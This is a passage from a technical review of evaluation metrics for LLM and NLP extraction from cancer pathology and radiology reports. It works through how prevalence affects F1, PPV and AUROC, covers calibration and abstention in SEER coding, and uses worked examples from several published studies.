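At 2% prevalence, 200 of the 10,000 reports contain the finding and the model catches 190 of them. It also wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800, or 5%. Only 28% of its 680 flags are correct, so someone checking them would read between three and four flagged reports for each real case. Accuracy stays at 0.95 because the model correctly classifies 95% of reports with the finding and 95% of those without it.

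This is why F1 on an enriched test set is a misleading guide to routine use. A researcher who tests this model on 200 reports with the finding and 200 without would expect 190 true positives, 10 false positives and an F1 of 0.95. That F1 is correct for the test set, which has one negative report for each positive one, but the hospital's archive has 49 negative reports for each positive one.

The model would need a specificity of 99.7% to reach an F1 of 0.90 at 2% prevalence with the same sensitivity. That means 32 false positives instead of 490. A specificity of 99% would give an F1 of only 0.78. These two specificities would be hard to distinguish on the enriched test, because its 200 negative reports would produce about two false positives at 99% and fewer than one at 99.7%.

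By contrast, a very common finding makes a poor model look good. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier from the MOSSAIC project to identify pathology reports describing cancers that the Kentucky Cancer Registry must record. They tested it on 418,166 other reports. On those that staff had already linked to a registered cancer case, F1 was 0.989, although the model wrongly flagged 79% of the non-reportable reports. The published figures imply that about 97% of the linked reports were reportable, so a program that flagged every linked report would have had an F1 of about 0.987.

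The full test set resembles what the registry receives, and 37% of its reports were reportable. F1 was lower on this set, at 0.922, but flagging every report would have given an F1 of only 0.54. The classifier wrongly flagged 9.7% of non-reportable reports. The lower score is therefore much better evidence that the classifier works.

### What accuracy and sensitivity leave out

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, strongly favours F1 over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the condition. This is good advice for comparing models on one test set, because a model that never reports the condition can have high accuracy but gets an F1 of zero. Using F1 does not make scores from different test sets comparable.

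*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy can be a lenient test when a finding is rare. The study used five LLMs to determine whether 300 German radiology reports from Basel described metastases in each relevant part of the body. The reference had 193 positive and 2,441 negative answers. Human coders were 98.4% accurate, and all five models met the criterion for noninferiority, which was accuracy no more than 5 percentage points lower. A program that always answered "absent" would have found no metastases but been 92.7% accurate, less than a percentage point short of passing.

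The table compares these results with those for two other rare findings. The first, from Mallick and Roy's study of oral cancer, is an involved margin, which means that the tumour reaches the edge of the removed tissue. The second is triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks oestrogen receptors, progesterone receptors and excess HER2. Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, looked for it in 532 TCGA reports. Several values in the table are calculated from other published figures.

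| Finding | Reader | True cases | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involved margin | Tev1 4B | 33 of 1,113 | 97.0% | 98.2% | 48% | 84% |
| Involved margin | GLM-5.3-flash | 33 of 1,113 | 97.0% | 99.7% | 94% | 97% |
| Triple-negative cancer | GPT-4o mini | 53 of 532 | 90.0% | 98.1% | 85% | 96% |
| Metastasis, by site | gpt-oss:120b | 193 of 2,634 | 92.7% | 97.6% | 75% | 91% |
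| Metastasis, by site | llama3.3:70b | 193 of 2,634 | 92.7% | 95.7% | 92% | 65% |
| Metastasis, by site | Human coders | 193 of 2,634 | 92.7% | 98.4% | 91% | 87% |

Tev1, one of the decision models, missed 17 of the 33 involved margins but was still 98.2% accurate on the question. In Basel, gpt-oss was the most accurate LLM on metastases but missed about a quarter of them, while the human coders missed about 9%. Llama, the least accurate of the five, found about as many metastases as the human coders did, but more than a third of those it reported were not in the reference.

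Rare findings can make AUROC misleading too. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* gives the example of prenatal screening for trisomies, where accuracy and AUROC were both high despite poor sensitivity.

Sensitivity does not take false positives into account. The Kentucky registry had been using a version of the classifier trained on reports from Seattle. On the full test set, the new version raised sensitivity only slightly, from 99.0% to 99.7%, but it cut the false-positive rate from 18.3% to 9.7%, which spares staff about 22,700 unnecessary reviews in that test set.

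Papers sometimes give "accuracy" for one class without making clear whether it is a sensitivity or a PPV. Passweg and colleagues report that the best LLMs were 77.4% accurate for progression. This figure appears to be a PPV, because it nearly equals the highest PPV in their separate analysis of progression against everything else. The best F1 in that analysis, 86.6%, implies a sensitivity of about 98%, so the models apparently found nearly all the progressions but also reported many that had not happened. A reader who took 77.4% for a sensitivity would instead conclude that the models missed almost a quarter of progressions.

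### Weighing misses against false alarms

F1 gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, since FN and FP each appear once in the denominator. F-beta lets the researcher change this:

F*β* = (1 + *β*²)TP / ((1 + *β*²)TP + *β*²FN + FP)

In F-beta, one miss counts as much as *β*² false alarms, which is four in F2 and a quarter of one in F0.5. F-beta still depends on prevalence. In the example with 200 true cases in 10,000 reports, F2 is 0.64, compared with 0.95 in a balanced test set.

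The Kentucky team trained three versions of its classifier, two of which put extra weight on not missing reportable cancers. The F2 and F3 scores below are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity.

| Extra weight | Missed reports | False alarms | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 3,700 | about 5,500 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| 15 to 1 | 478 | 25,448 | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.981 |
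| 30 to 1 | about 310 | about 33,700 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.977 |

Hands and colleagues rejected the version with the best F1 and chose the 15-to-1 version, because it missed the fewest cancer reports while keeping the false-positive rate below 10%. Compared with the unweighted version, it produces about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer report it finds. The unweighted version would still have scored higher on F2, which gives one missed report the same weight as only four false alarms. F3 raises that weight to nine, so the registry's chosen version would have scored higher.

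Wanting high sensitivity is therefore not enough reason to use F2. Researchers should ask the people who will check the output how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and use the square root of that number as *β*. A rule like the registry's may be easier to defend, since staff can convert both parts into missed cancers and hours of work.

The table probably undercounts false alarms. Reviewers reread 300 reports from the "reportable" group and decided that 62 were not reportable. The chosen model had flagged 61 of those 62. The model's published PPV is 0.86, but by this estimate the true value is closer to 0.7.

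### Averages over several classes

A field such as grade has one F1 for each possible value, and papers usually combine them into a single number. Suppose a model assigns grades to 1,000 tumours:

| Reference | Model: grade 1 | Model: grade 2 | Model: grade 3 | Total | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 884 | 14 | 2 | 900 | 0.98 |
| Grade 2 | 7 | 72 | 1 | 80 | 0.85 |
| Grade 3 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.30 |

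The model recognises only 4 of the 20 grade 3 tumours, which are the most aggressive. How much this affects the overall score depends on the average:

| Average | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | Pools all decisions | 0.96 |
| Weighted F1 | Weights each class by its number of true cases | 0.96 |
| Macro F1 | Weights all classes equally | 0.71 |
| Macro recall | Averages the sensitivities of the classes | 0.69 |

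Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label, so reporting both adds no information. He also finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Weighted F1 does not correct for unequal classes, though its name may suggest that it does; here grade 3 contributes only 2% of the score.

Macro F1 is the better choice when rare classes matter. *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification* (2025) uses it for T and N categories because performance on less frequent ones, such as T4 and N3, is clinically important. But macro F1 depends on the class mix, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out. If the grading model kept the same error rates on a test set with equal numbers of each grade, macro F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.64. The F1 for grade 1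 would drop from 0.98 to 0.74, because the test set would contain many more grade 3 tumours for the model to mistake for grade 1. Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, would stay at 0.69.

Some papers instead calculate macro F1 as the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. For the grading model this gives 0.74 instead of 0.71, and Opitz notes that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Only 24% of the 42 shared-task papers he examined gave a formula for their metric. "Macro average" can also mean an average over fields, as it does in the study by Spaanderman and colleagues. That average does not show how the model handles rare values within each field.

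Accuracy and F1 can differ widely on the same output. For HER2 status, GPT-4o mini's best configuration had an accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of 93.8% to 97.3%, but an F1 of only 56.6%. Jain and colleagues scored four possible answers, including "equivocal", so the F1 is presumably a macro average that includes very low scores on the less common answers.

Macro averages are also less stable, because a class with three cases counts as much as one with 300. Researchers sometimes merge or drop rare classes, which is reasonable but makes the task easier. *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes* (O’Brien Del Campo, Lituiev and colleagues, 2026) dropped one of 13 fields, the date of response to first treatment, because fewer than 10% of notes contained it. For the other 12, the F1 of the best method ranged from 0.59 to 0.99. *An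 NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* kept its rare class, 13 cases in which the biopsy result did not fit the scan, and warns that its scores may be inflated.

The best remedy is to publish the results for each class with its number of cases. In Kentucky, overall sensitivity was 99.7%, and the model missed 0.01% of breast cancer reports and 0.05% of lung cancer reports. Its miss rates were highest for cancers that are rare in the data, such as tongue, mouth and gum cancers. Some of these misses are probably labeling errors. When Hands and colleagues read 30 of the missed reports, 26 contained nothing reportable. The other four were real misses, all of them unusual cases.

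### "Not stated" as an answer

For many fields, the most common correct answer is "not stated". If a tenth of reports mention a biomarker, a model that always gives this answer is 90% accurate without extracting any values.

Even a model that does extract values can add many wrong ones to a database. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports mention the biomarker. The model extracts 90 of those values correctly and leaves the other 10 blank, but it also enters a value for 45 of the 900 reports that don't mention the biomarker. Its accuracy is 94.5%, yet a third of the 135 values in the database are wrong. Researchers should therefore give separate figures for how often the model was right when the report gave a value and how often it left the field blank when the report gave none.

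In a set of 1,113 oral cancer reports, one field records whether the tumour has "worst pattern of invasion 5", an aggressive way of growing at its edge, but 697 of the reports do not state the pattern. Qwen3.5 9B found all 127 cases with almost no false positives, but its accuracy on the field was only 39.9%. It was wrong on about 669 reports, and only 289 reports stated some other result, so it must have entered a value for at least 380 of the reports that gave none. A doctor could rely on this model to find the aggressive pattern, but a researcher could not rely on it to count how often pathologists assess the pattern.

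*A comparative study of large language model-based zero-shot inference* (Sushil, Zack and colleagues, 2024), from the University of California, San Francisco, used 769 breast pathology reports in which clinicians and medical students had labelled 12 fields. "Unknown" was the most common answer in 8 of the 12. The researchers chose macro F1 over accuracy to estimate performance on the rarer answers reliably. GPT-4, without training examples, averaged a macro F1 of 0.86, and the best model trained on the labelled reports averaged 0.75. The difference was statistically significant only for margin status, where the trained model had seen few examples of some answers. The test set had 100 reports, so an answer that occurs in 3% of reports would appear about three times.

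GPT-4 often labeled a finding as negative when the correct label was "unknown". For example, a needle biopsy of benign chest tissue had not sampled any lymph nodes, but GPT-4 labeled the nodes as not involved. A research database using that label would count the patient as node-negative.

Technical failures can also count as correct under this class. Sushil and colleagues scored 24 unreadable responses from ClinicalCamel, an open-weight medical LLM, as "Unknown". Jain and colleagues and O’Brien Del Campo and colleagues handled failed output in much the same way. A failure scored this way is wrong if the report contains a value but correct if it doesn't. If 70% of reports give no value for a field, a model that crashed every time would be 70% accurate on that field. A separate "failed" category that always counts as wrong avoids this.

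### Recomputing PPV for another hospital

To estimate PPV at another hospital, a reader needs the model's sensitivity and specificity and the local prevalence of the finding. Papers often omit specificity, but a reader can usually calculate it if the paper reports how many reports had the finding and how many did not.

| The paper gives | The reader can calculate |
|---|---|
| All four cells of the confusion matrix | Sensitivity and specificity directly |
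| Sensitivity and PPV | FP = TP(1 − PPV) / PPV, then specificity = 1 − FP / negatives |
| F1 and PPV | Sensitivity = F1 × PPV / (2PPV − F1), then as above |
| Accuracy and sensitivity | Specificity = (accuracy − *pSe*) / (1 − *p*) |
| Only F1, only accuracy or only a macro average | Neither sensitivity nor specificity |

Fields with more than two values need the full confusion matrix because the PPV for grade 3, for example, depends on how often the model mislabels each of the other grades as grade 3. Researchers can also restate precision and F1 for a reference prevalence. *Mind your prevalence!* reviews this method and the advice to report the class ratio.

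The triple-negative study reports 45 true positives, 8 false negatives, 2 false positives and 477 true negatives. Suppose a hospital searches all its breast pathology reports, including benign biopsies, and 2% of them describe triple-negative cancer. PPV would fall from 96% to about 81% (0.02 × 0.849 / (0.02 × 0.849 + 0.98 × 0.0042)). This estimate rests on only two false positives, and the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate gives a PPV range of 53% to 94%.

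The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at the new hospital, but both can change if patients or reporting style differ there. In the simulations in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, sensitivity fell and specificity rose as positive cases became rarer, presumably because models trained on few positive cases favour the more common negative answer.

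A hospital that can run the model on its own reports can calculate PPV without the published specificity. Opitz shows that PPV equals sensitivity times prevalence, divided by the share of reports that the model flags. In the 10,000-report example, the model flags 6.8%, so PPV is 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.068, or 0.28. The hospital still has to estimate its prevalence separately, because the model's count of flagged reports includes false positives.

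Reading a random sample of the flagged reports is simpler still and measures PPV directly. Sampling the unflagged reports to estimate sensitivity works poorly. In the example, the 9,320 unflagged reports contain only 10 missed cases, so a random sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none of them. Sensitivity for a rare finding therefore usually has to be measured on an enriched test set.

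## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC measures how well a model ranks reports. It stays the same when a finding becomes rarer, while F1 and PPV fall, so it is attractive for comparing results from hospitals with different patients. But it doesn't show which reports the model will flag or how many of those flags will be wrong, which a hospital also needs to know.

### From scores to a curve

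Suppose a model gives each of ten reports a score, such as a probability of metastasis, and four of the reports describe metastasis. The table lists the reports from the highest score to the lowest. Each row shows the results if the hospital sets the threshold at that report's score, so that the model flags that report and all those above it. The false-positive rate, or 1 minus specificity, is the share of reports not describing metastasis that the model flags.

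| Score | Metastasis in the reference | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Yes | 1/4 | 0/6 | 1/1 |
| 0.91 | Yes | 2/4 | 0/6 | 2/2 |
| 0.85 | No | 2/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 0.74 | Yes | 3/4 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.60 | No | 3/4 | 2/6 | 3/5 |
| 0.42 | No | 3/4 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 0.33 | Yes | 4/4 | 3/6 | 4/7 |
| 0.20 | No | 4/4 | 4/6 | 4/8 |
| 0.11 | No | 4/4 | 5/6 | 4/9 |
| 0.04 | No | 4/4 | 6/6 | 4/10 |

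The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the model flags nothing. As the threshold moves down the table, each true case moves the curve up by a quarter and each non-case moves it right by a sixth. A perfect model's curve goes straight up and then right, so the area under it is 1. Random scores give roughly a diagonal line and an area of 0.5.

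Each non-case adds a column one-sixth wide to the area under the curve, and the column's height is the share of true cases that score higher than that non-case. The heights here are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since the true case scores higher in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a true case and a non-case. This share is the probability that defines AUROC, with ties counting as half.

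### One AUROC, many false-alarm rates

If each non-case in the table occurred ten times, each true case would still outrank the same share of non-cases, so AUROC would stay at 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.74, the model would flag ten non-cases instead of one, so PPV would fall from 75% to 23%.

AUROC depends on how difficult the non-cases are. If a researcher doubles the number of non-cases by adding benign skin biopsies that the model ranks below every case, an AUROC of 0.80 rises to 0.90.

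A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that the scores of true cases and non-cases follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. An AUROC of 0.95 then means that the two averages are √2 × 1.645, or 2.33, standard deviations apart. A threshold that finds 90% of the true cases is 1.28 standard deviations below their average, which puts it 1.04 above the average of the non-cases. About 15% of non-cases score higher than that. The table shows this model's results at five thresholds, on 10,000 reports of which 2% contain the finding.

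| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Cases found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 100 | 98 | 51% |
| 80% | 7% | 160 | 675 | 19% |
| 90% | 15% | 180 | 1,451 | 11% |
| 95% | 25% | 190 | 2,429 | 7% |
| 99% | 50% | 198 | 4,901 | 4% |

Another model could have the same AUROC, 0.95, and be far more useful. Suppose it scores 90% of true cases above every non-case, because the finding is explicit in those reports, and ranks the other 10% at random among the non-cases. Its AUROC is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it can find 90% of the cases with no false positives. A paper should therefore report sensitivity and the false-positive rate at the threshold that users will apply.

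Researchers should choose that threshold on development reports, as they would a prompt, but it may still not suit another institution. If all scores are somewhat higher at a new hospital, AUROC stays the same but the old threshold produces more false alarms. Hands and colleagues report that the Seattle-trained classifier that wrongly flagged 18.3% of non-reportable reports in Kentucky had been 98.6% accurate in Seattle.

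### The dispute over precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity at each threshold. One common way to calculate the area under it, AUPRC, is to average the PPVs in the rows of the true cases. For the ten reports this gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4, or 0.83, which happens to equal the AUROC. With ten times as many non-cases, AUPRC falls to 0.59.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that the precision–recall curve's sensitivity to prevalence is an advantage. In their simulations, ROC curves looked equally good whether or not true cases were rare, while precision–recall curves showed the drop in PPV when cases were rare. Many researchers have since treated AUPRC as the right measure for rare findings.

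McDermott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, disagree that rarity is a reason to prefer it. They show that the two areas differ only in how they weight false positives. If *p* is the prevalence and each average runs over the scores of the true cases, then

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − average of ((1 − *p*) × false-positive rate / share of reports flagged)

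Few reports are flagged at a high threshold, so dividing by the share of reports flagged gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the list. In the ten-report example, swapping the reports at 0.85 and 0.74 corrects one wrongly ordered pair, and so does swapping those at 0.42 and 0.33. Either swap raises AUROC to 0.875, but the first raises AUPRC to 0.89 and the second only to 0.85. McDermott and colleagues warn that choosing models by AUPRC can therefore favour groups of patients in whom the finding is common, since their reports tend to have the highest scores.

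Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. The precision–recall curve better shows how many flags will be wrong, provided the test set has a realistic prevalence. For choosing between models, AUPRC suits a team that will read only the 100 top-ranked reports better than it suits a cancer registry, which needs nearly every case, including those ranked low. AUPRC is also a poor basis for comparing studies, because a model with random scores has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, which can differ between studies.

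### When an LLM gives only an answer

An LLM that answers "yes" or "no" has a single sensitivity and a single specificity, which give one point on the graph. Some papers still report an AUROC by drawing straight lines from that point to the two corners. Writing *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, a true case outranks a non-case with probability *SeSp*, when the model answers both correctly. They tie when the model gives both the same answer, and ties count as half:

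AUROC = *SeSp* + ½(*Se*(1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*)*Sp*) = (*Se* + *Sp*) / 2

When a model outputs only yes/no labels, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. In the Basel study of metastases, it would be about 0.87 for gpt-oss and 0.94 for Llama, even though Llama's PPV was only 65%.

Comparing an AUROC calculated from an LLM's yes-or-no answers with the AUROC of a model that returns scores is unfair to the LLM. The normal-curve model has an AUROC of 0.95, but if it returned only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC would be at most 0.88 at any threshold.

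### Calibration and confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. AUROC does not measure this. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities would make them wrong but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

Calibrated probabilities make it easy to choose a threshold. If a hospital would accept 20 false alarms to avoid one miss, it should flag every report with a probability above 1 / (1 + 20), or 4.8%. But calibration depends on prevalence. Suppose a model is calibrated on a test set in which half the reports contain the finding, and it gives one report a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1. At 2% prevalence, the odds are 9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.18 to 1, so the true probability is about 16%.

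The two main ways to get a score from an LLM are to ask it to state its confidence and to read the probabilities it assigned to the tokens (words or word fragments) in its answer. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract the degree of narrowing in each coronary artery from CT reports, using six categories. The model agreed with a radiologist's annotation for 967 of 1,077 vessels. Of the 110 errors, 103 were off by only one category.

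AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. The researchers also built a baseline that predicted errors from the extracted narrowing, the amount of calcium in the patient's arteries and the vessel involved, without using any confidence score.

| Measure of uncertainty | AUROC alone | AUROC with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
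| None | – | 0.805 |
| Probability gap between the two likeliest tokens | 0.580 | 0.862 |
| Perplexity, which is high when the chosen tokens had low probabilities | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| Ambiguity of the report, as rated by the model | 0.729 | 0.825 |

None of these measures predicted errors as well as the baseline. The token gap was the weakest predictor on its own but improved the baseline the most when combined with it. This may be because some categories normally have smaller gaps than others, so a small gap is informative only when compared with the gaps for other answers in the same category.

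The study also illustrates the difference between ranking and calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), so lower is better. Predicting a 10.2% chance of error for every vessel would give a Brier score of 0.0917. Predictions based on perplexity alone scored 0.0914, so their probabilities were almost uninformative despite an AUROC of 0.784. Combining the baseline with the token gap lowered the Brier score to 0.0702.

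The token gap alone would not save reviewers much work. When Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues divided the vessels at the median gap, the more uncertain half contained 69 of the 110 errors. A hospital that reviewed only that half would read 538 answers and miss 41 errors in the other half, an error rate of 7.6%. The combined predictions should work better. Some of the errors may be disagreements between readers, because only one radiologist annotated each report.

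A model's confidence in an extracted value doesn't show that the report itself is right. In a larger group of 1,641 vessels, the CT result and a later invasive angiogram disagreed for 29% on whether the vessel was seriously narrowed. Adding the token gap to the baseline raised the AUROC for predicting these disagreements only from 0.618 to 0.625. The LLM had extracted the value correctly for 38 of the 42 disagreements that also had a radiologist's annotation.

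### BB-TEN: extracting stage or inferring it

A model can also achieve a high AUROC by using information other than the fact it is supposed to extract. In *Generalizable and automated classification of TNM stage from pathology reports*, Kefeli, Berkowitz and colleagues (2024) developed BB-TEN, which has separate classifiers for T, N and M (distant metastasis) stage. They fine-tuned a BERT-type model on TCGA reports, using 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. They then ran the classifiers, without further training, on reports from Columbia University's medical centre, produced from 2010 to 2019. The reference stages for the Columbia reports came from the hospital's tumour registry.

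| | T (1 to 4) | N (0 to 3) | M (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA reports with a known value | 6,887 | 5,678 | 4,608 |
| TCGA reports that do not state it explicitly | 35.8% | 66.5% | 95.1% |
| Columbia patients with a known value | 7,792 | 6,140 | 2,245 |
| Columbia reports that do not state it explicitly | 15.3% | 20.3% | 94.7% |
| AUROC at Columbia | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.815 |

For T and N, the AUROC is the average of each category's AUROC against all the others. These results are good evidence that the classifiers work at a second institution, since most Columbia reports state both T and N. A comparison with an older model supports this. That model could process only the first 512 tokens of a report and had an AUROC of 0.779 for N, compared with 0.912 for BB-TEN, which processed up to 2,048. The models differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that BB-TEN used information from later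 in the report.

BB-TEN's AUROC of 0.815 for M mainly measures how well it infers M from reports that don't state it. AUROC is based on pairs of one M0 and one M1 report. If explicit statements are equally common in both groups, only about 10% of these pairs include a report that states M. Even if BB-TEN ranked all of those pairs correctly, it would need an AUROC of about 0.79 on the other 90% to reach 0.815 overall.

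A model can legitimately infer some metastases from a report. For example, a liver biopsy report that finds colon cancer describes a distant metastasis, whether or not the pathologist writes "M1". But a model can also rank patients by clues such as cancer type, tumour size or the number of positive lymph nodes, which make metastasis more likely without showing that it is present. Both kinds of inference can raise AUROC. A research team could use such a ranking to decide which records to read first, but a registry should not record a likely metastasis as a known one.

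BB-TEN also has no "not stated" output. Kefeli and colleagues removed the category MX, for metastasis that cannot be assessed, because the official staging rules no longer include it. This makes sense for staging patients, but an extraction model then has to output M0 or M1 even when the report has no information on metastasis.

The training labels were another weakness. Only 6.7% of the TCGA reports with a known M stage were labelled M1, because TCGA preferred patients without metastases. When the researchers checked ten reports, all five M0 labels fitted the official definition, but two of the five M1 labels did not. With so few reports checked, the true share of wrong M1 labels could be anywhere from 12% to 77%.

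AUROC for M was lower on the TCGA test reports, at 0.75, than at Columbia. The faulty labels may be one reason, but the test set contained only about 46 M1 reports, so chance could also explain the difference.

A model with an AUROC of 0.815 would produce many false alarms in use. If its scores for M1 and M0 patients followed normal distributions with equal variance, finding 90% of Columbia's M1 patients would mean wrongly flagging about half of the M0 patients. With 20.1% of patients having M1 disease, only about 31% of flagged patients would have it (the PPV). To measure extraction, researchers would need separate results for reports that state the M category, reports that describe a metastasis in other words, and reports that give no direct evidence.

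### Leaving uncertain reports to people

A system can abstain on the reports where its confidence is lowest and leave them to a person. The automatic coding software in the National Cancer Institute's surveillance programme, SEER, does this with a neural network called HiSAN.

Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, explains how HiSAN learns to do this. The network has an extra output for abstaining, and training minimises a modified loss. If *q* is the probability of abstaining, *c* the probability of the correct code and *α* a penalty that the developers choose, the loss for one report is

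(1 − *q*) × −log(*c* / (1 − *q*)) + *α* × −log(1 − *q*)

The first term penalises wrong codes but shrinks as the model abstains more, and the second penalises abstaining. If *α* is close to zero, the model can minimise its loss by abstaining on every report, while a high *α* makes it code nearly every report. The developers can therefore adjust *α* to code more reports automatically or to code them more accurately.

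HiSAN's accuracy exceeds 98% only when it can abstain from coding some reports. In *Path-BigBird*, Chandrashekar, Lyngaas and colleagues (2024) tested it without abstention on 394,351 recent reports, alongside a BERT-type model they had pretrained on SEER pathology reports. The table shows the Path-BigBird version that did best on histology.

| Field | Possible values | HiSAN accuracy | HiSAN macro F1 | Path-BigBird accuracy | Path-BigBird macro F1 |
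|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 70 | 92.8% | 0.70 | 92.9% | 0.70 |
| Sub-site | 324 | 70.7% | 0.34 | 72.3% | 0.36 |
| Laterality | 7 | 92.1% | 0.54 | 92.6% | 0.57 |
| Histology | 626 | 79.3% | 0.33 | 80.7% | 0.37 |
| Behaviour | 4 | 97.6% | 0.89 | 97.9% | 0.91 |

Some of the errors are probably unavoidable. Registrars assign codes to a tumour, and the test applied those codes to every report about it. If a biopsy report mentions only "left breast" but a later report places the tumour in the upper outer quadrant, the model would be marked wrong for not giving that sub-site on the biopsy report. The macro F1 scores are low because of rare codes. Path-BigBird had an F1 of zero for 227 histology codes, each of which had at most six test reports.

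Abstention can also make sensitivity look better than it is. A related SEER model for detecting metastasis leaves a report to a person when its confidence is below 0.955. With this threshold, average sensitivity rose from 0.894 to 0.969, but the higher figure excludes the reports on which the model abstained.

| Reference label | Reports | Share left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No metastasis | 43,286 | 18% |
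| Metastasis | 14,959 | 48% |
| Undetermined | 2,226 | 69% |

The model abstains on almost half of the reports that describe metastasis, so it can find at most 52% of them on its own. The abstentions are still useful because about 44% of the reports left to staff describe metastasis, compared with 25% of all reports. But the sensitivity of the whole process depends on how well staff read those reports, and the 0.969 does not measure that.

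Abstention also distorts comparisons between models. Hanson compares the SEER model's F1 after abstention, 0.960, with 0.825 for Llama 3 8B, which had to answer every report. Without abstention, the SEER model's F1 is 0.878, so more than half of its apparent lead comes from skipping difficult reports.

SEER's automatic coding has spread to more registries, but the share of reports it codes has grown little. In March 2024 the National Cancer Institute counted 19 registries using it and estimated that it saved 14,000 hours a year. The institute aimed to raise the share coded automatically from 23–27% to 50% by the end of that year. By September 22 registries were using it, and Hanson's slides gave the share as about 32% in one place and 23–27% in another. *PathLlama* (Krawczuk, Gounley and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest published figure, about 30%, so the programme evidently missed its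 target.

Even partial automation may have made cancer statistics more timely. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), which helped develop the software, says the time from diagnosis to processing of the pathology report fell from 22 months to 14. ORNL credits the software with a critical role but does not separate the software's effect from that of other changes.

HiSAN is less accurate and less confident on less common categories, so the reports left to registrars include a disproportionate share of rare cancers. To address this, Krawczuk and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about four million SEER reports. The resulting model, PathLlama, had only slightly higher micro F1 than HiSAN but considerably higher macro F1 for sub-site, laterality and histology. They present it as a possible way to code more reports, but do not report that any registry has adopted it.

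## Finding the errors that an average score hides

F1, accuracy and AUROC measure how often a model is wrong, but not what it gets wrong. A misspelt test name and a reversed test result can lower the score by the same amount. To judge whether the output is fit for use, researchers have to read the errors, sort them by cause and clinical importance, and check whether they cluster in particular cancers, hospitals or patients.

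### Same F1, different harm

A hypothetical test set contains 200 breast cancer reports that all state HER2 status, 40 positive and 160 negative. Two models each return one value per report, and the researchers score the values by exact match.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 180 |
| Right meaning, different wording | 20 | 0 |
| Positive recorded as negative | 0 | 8 |
| Negative recorded as positive | 0 | 12 |
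| F1, exact match | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 after normalising the wording | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Model A writes "not overexpressed" where the reference has "negative", which a synonym list would fix. Model B records 8 of the 40 HER2-positive patients as negative, so a search for candidates for trastuzumab, a drug that targets HER2, would miss a fifth of them. Of the 44 patients it records as positive, 12 are actually negative. Lenient matching might not distinguish the two kinds of error, because some lenient rules count reversed results as correct.

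Published studies differ in the same way. In *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models*, Hein, Christie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract diagnoses, specimen details and tissue staining results from 152 kidney tumour reports. Of the 1,413 values, 84.1% matched the reference exactly, but the reviewers found only 14 major errors (1.0%). In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer care. The model was 95.3% accurate, but 2.9% of its answers contained clinically significant errors.

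The less accurate system therefore made fewer serious errors. About one mismatch in sixteen was serious in the kidney study, compared with more than half in the Finnish one. The comparison is rough, because each team used its own definition of "serious" and Hein and colleagues had refined their prompts on the same 152 reports. Still, accuracy was a poor guide to the number of serious errors. Hein (2025), in *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar*, calls F1 scores in this setting "at best smoke tests", meaning quick checks that catch only obvious failures.

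### Running an error analysis

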